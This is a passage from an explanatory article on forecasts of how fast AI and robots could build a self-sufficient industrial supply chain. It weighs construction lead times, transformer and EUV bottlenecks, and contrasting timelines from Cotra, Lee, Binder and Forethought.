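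For the American economy, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that a half-year delay for buildings and other structures lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 to 12 months, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 17 months. Materials arrive throughout a project, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and a two-year delay corresponds to buildings that take about four years to construct.

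Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives figures for data centres, power plants and fabs. The figures for mines are rough.

| Project | Usual time | Construction alone, or a fast example |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 1–2 years | 168 days |
| AI data centre | 1–2 years | 122 days (xAI's Colossus) |
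| Large power plant | 2–6 years | About 2 years |
| Major fab upgrade | About 2 years | 12–18 months for delivery of the main tools |
| New advanced fab | 4–5 years | 2.5–3 years |
| Large mine | Often more than 10 years from discovery | 2–4 years |

Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in an AI company's computing power adds about a year between planning and use. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next increase, so longer projects delay the ones that follow. If past trends continued, one company would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but these delays would push that closer to 2035. Epoch AI grants that robots or a government willing to pay could shorten the delays.

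Robots working day and night without permits would remove much of the wait, but some steps would still take time. Concrete needs days or weeks to harden, new furnace linings crack if they heat up too fast, and chemical plants have to condition their catalysts. A new fab needs many rounds of test wafers, each taking up to three months, before most of its chips work. In Binder's fast case, robots and AI cut the time it takes to get heavy plants working after construction by about two-thirds.

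Binder also leaves out queues. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but Counting Atoms reports that buyers wait 128 to 160 weeks. It argues that even with $30 billion, adding enough capacity would take at least three to four years, partly because plants for the special steel in transformer cores take five years to start up. It concludes that expanding AI's infrastructure takes three to seven years regardless of spending. Binder and Counting Atoms can both be right, because a queue disappears only after somebody has built more plants. Some of the wait, though, comes from a shortage of skilled coil winders, which capable robots would end.

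Outside suppliers also save time by letting a base build plants in parallel. Suppose a steelworks, a transformer factory and a power station each take two years to build, and each needs products from the one before. An isolated base would need six years to build all three, while a base that could buy the first batch of steel and transformers could build them at the same time and finish in two.

### Whether chips would hold everything up

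Some readers of Binder's series expected chip production to be the slowest part. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the equipment needed and that the chip industry could expand. Binder also distinguished between how fast industry could grow starting with today's factories and how fast it could grow with the best mix of factories. One reader responded that extra spending might not speed up such a complex industry, and that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling, if not the first.

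Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that he expects EUV machines to become the final limit on AI computing by about 2030. *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a set of notes on the interview, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. Both figures are higher than the roughly 50 a year ASML has been selling. Producing a gigawatt of AI chips each year takes 3.5 machines, so 700 working machines could supply 200 gigawatts a year. According to LongPort, Patel sees a shortage of clean rooms as the tighter limit for now.

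Buyers could already afford to pay far more for EUV machines, but ASML can't make them quickly. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at about $50 billion and the cost of the 3.5 EUV machines it requires at $1.2 billion, or 2.4 per cent of that. If ASML charged ten times as much, the gigawatt would cost only about a fifth more. These figures support Binder's point that chipmaking equipment is a small part of the total cost, but that doesn't settle the dispute, which also depends on how quickly the equipment can be made.

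*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* describes a scenario in which AI does fab engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster, but there are no humanoid robots. ASML's machines now take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and in this scenario the company would still depend on specialised suppliers with their own limits.

Whether this would slow the rest of industry depends on how much computing each AI worker needs. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a million AIs use 0.4 gigawatts and replace about four million workers. At that rate, 200 gigawatts of new chips would replace about two billion workers in a year, so EUV would hardly limit growth. If each AI needed a hundred times as much computing, the same chips would replace only 20 million workers, and the critics would probably be right.

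A chip shortage would matter less to a small base. The world already has enough accelerators to run millions of AIs at the central estimate, and the base might be able to use older chips that can be made without EUV. The time to close the loop depends less on the number of EUV tools in the world than on how long machines would take to build and run one complete fab and all its suppliers without human help. Neither Binder's model nor Patel's forecast includes an estimate of that.

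### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and probably would within ten. She expects people to automate the physical supply chain while they improve the AI, so earlier systems will already be doing much of the work by the time AI can do every job. She therefore doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies could also take over suppliers that were slow to automate.

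Lee gives closing the loop a less than 10 per cent chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining failures would take to fix. The software now works, but Waymo still needs years to build up its fleet. Lee also wonders whether machines of steel and plastic can match a body that heals itself, since engineers can build aeroplanes but not a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

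Much of the gap between Lee's forecast and faster ones comes from the time before mass production begins. Lee expects that once a working prototype exists, it will take 10 to 20 years for the world to have between 100 million and a billion good robots. Lee's median forecast of 50 years therefore implies that the prototype is roughly 30 to 40 years away. Binder's round-the-clock case reaches hundreds of millions of robots by its eighth year.

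Humanoid makers are on course to ship about 50,000 robots in 2026. If output doubled every year and no robots wore out, in 2031 the total would pass three million, the earlier rough estimate of what a loop might need. It would pass 100 million in 2036. Lee agrees that growth becomes fairly predictable once production of a good robot takes off, but thinks today's robots are not good enough to start counting from. The robots would also need to last, because these totals assume that none wear out.

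Cotra's forecast includes the possibility that very capable AI will direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. The build times of fabs and power stations would then matter much less. Lee accepts that this could happen but thinks the research might take decades.

Forethought divides the change into three stages and doesn't date them. In the first, AI directs human workers. This might raise physical output about tenfold by making workers twice as productive and companies three times better organised, and by doubling the number of people who do manual work. The forum version of Forethought's article says this could happen within a few years. AI would still depend on people as much as before, though this stage could help them build the first automated factories.

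In the second stage, robots make more robots, and their number at first doubles in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. Forethought expects the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings, as the technology improves. If the rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on, and growth would reach physical limits after about six years. With five, it would take ten years. The third stage, nanotechnology, might bring doubling times of days or weeks. Forethought bases this range on animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

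Binder's more recent work leaves the start date open. In August, Binder wrote that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption matter little by comparison. In September, Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder about the series, and commented that Binder's analyses show rapid growth is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

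### What would change their minds

In a discussion with Lee, Cotra said that over the next two to three years she would watch whether robot hands improve and, if they are still poor, whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle would be cost rather than missing knowledge. She would also expect steady progress in general-purpose robots like those Google DeepMind has shown coping with small changes in their surroundings. If that progress stopped, she would move her forecast for the robot path later.

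Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoids became cheaper, easier to repair and much more numerous. If companies made few of them, Lee would take that as a sign that people were still essential, however quickly other robots advanced. Humanoid shipments rose in 2026, which is some evidence against Lee's forecast, but few of those robots do factory work, and there is little public data on how long they last.

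Cotra doesn't think the robots have to be humanoid. She would track how many people the AI supply chain still needs, and expect a slower timeline if that number didn't fall. The chip dispute has no agreed test, but ASML's output would be a useful one. If AI helped ASML and its suppliers make well over 100 EUV machines a year before 2030, the case for Patel's limit would look much weaker.
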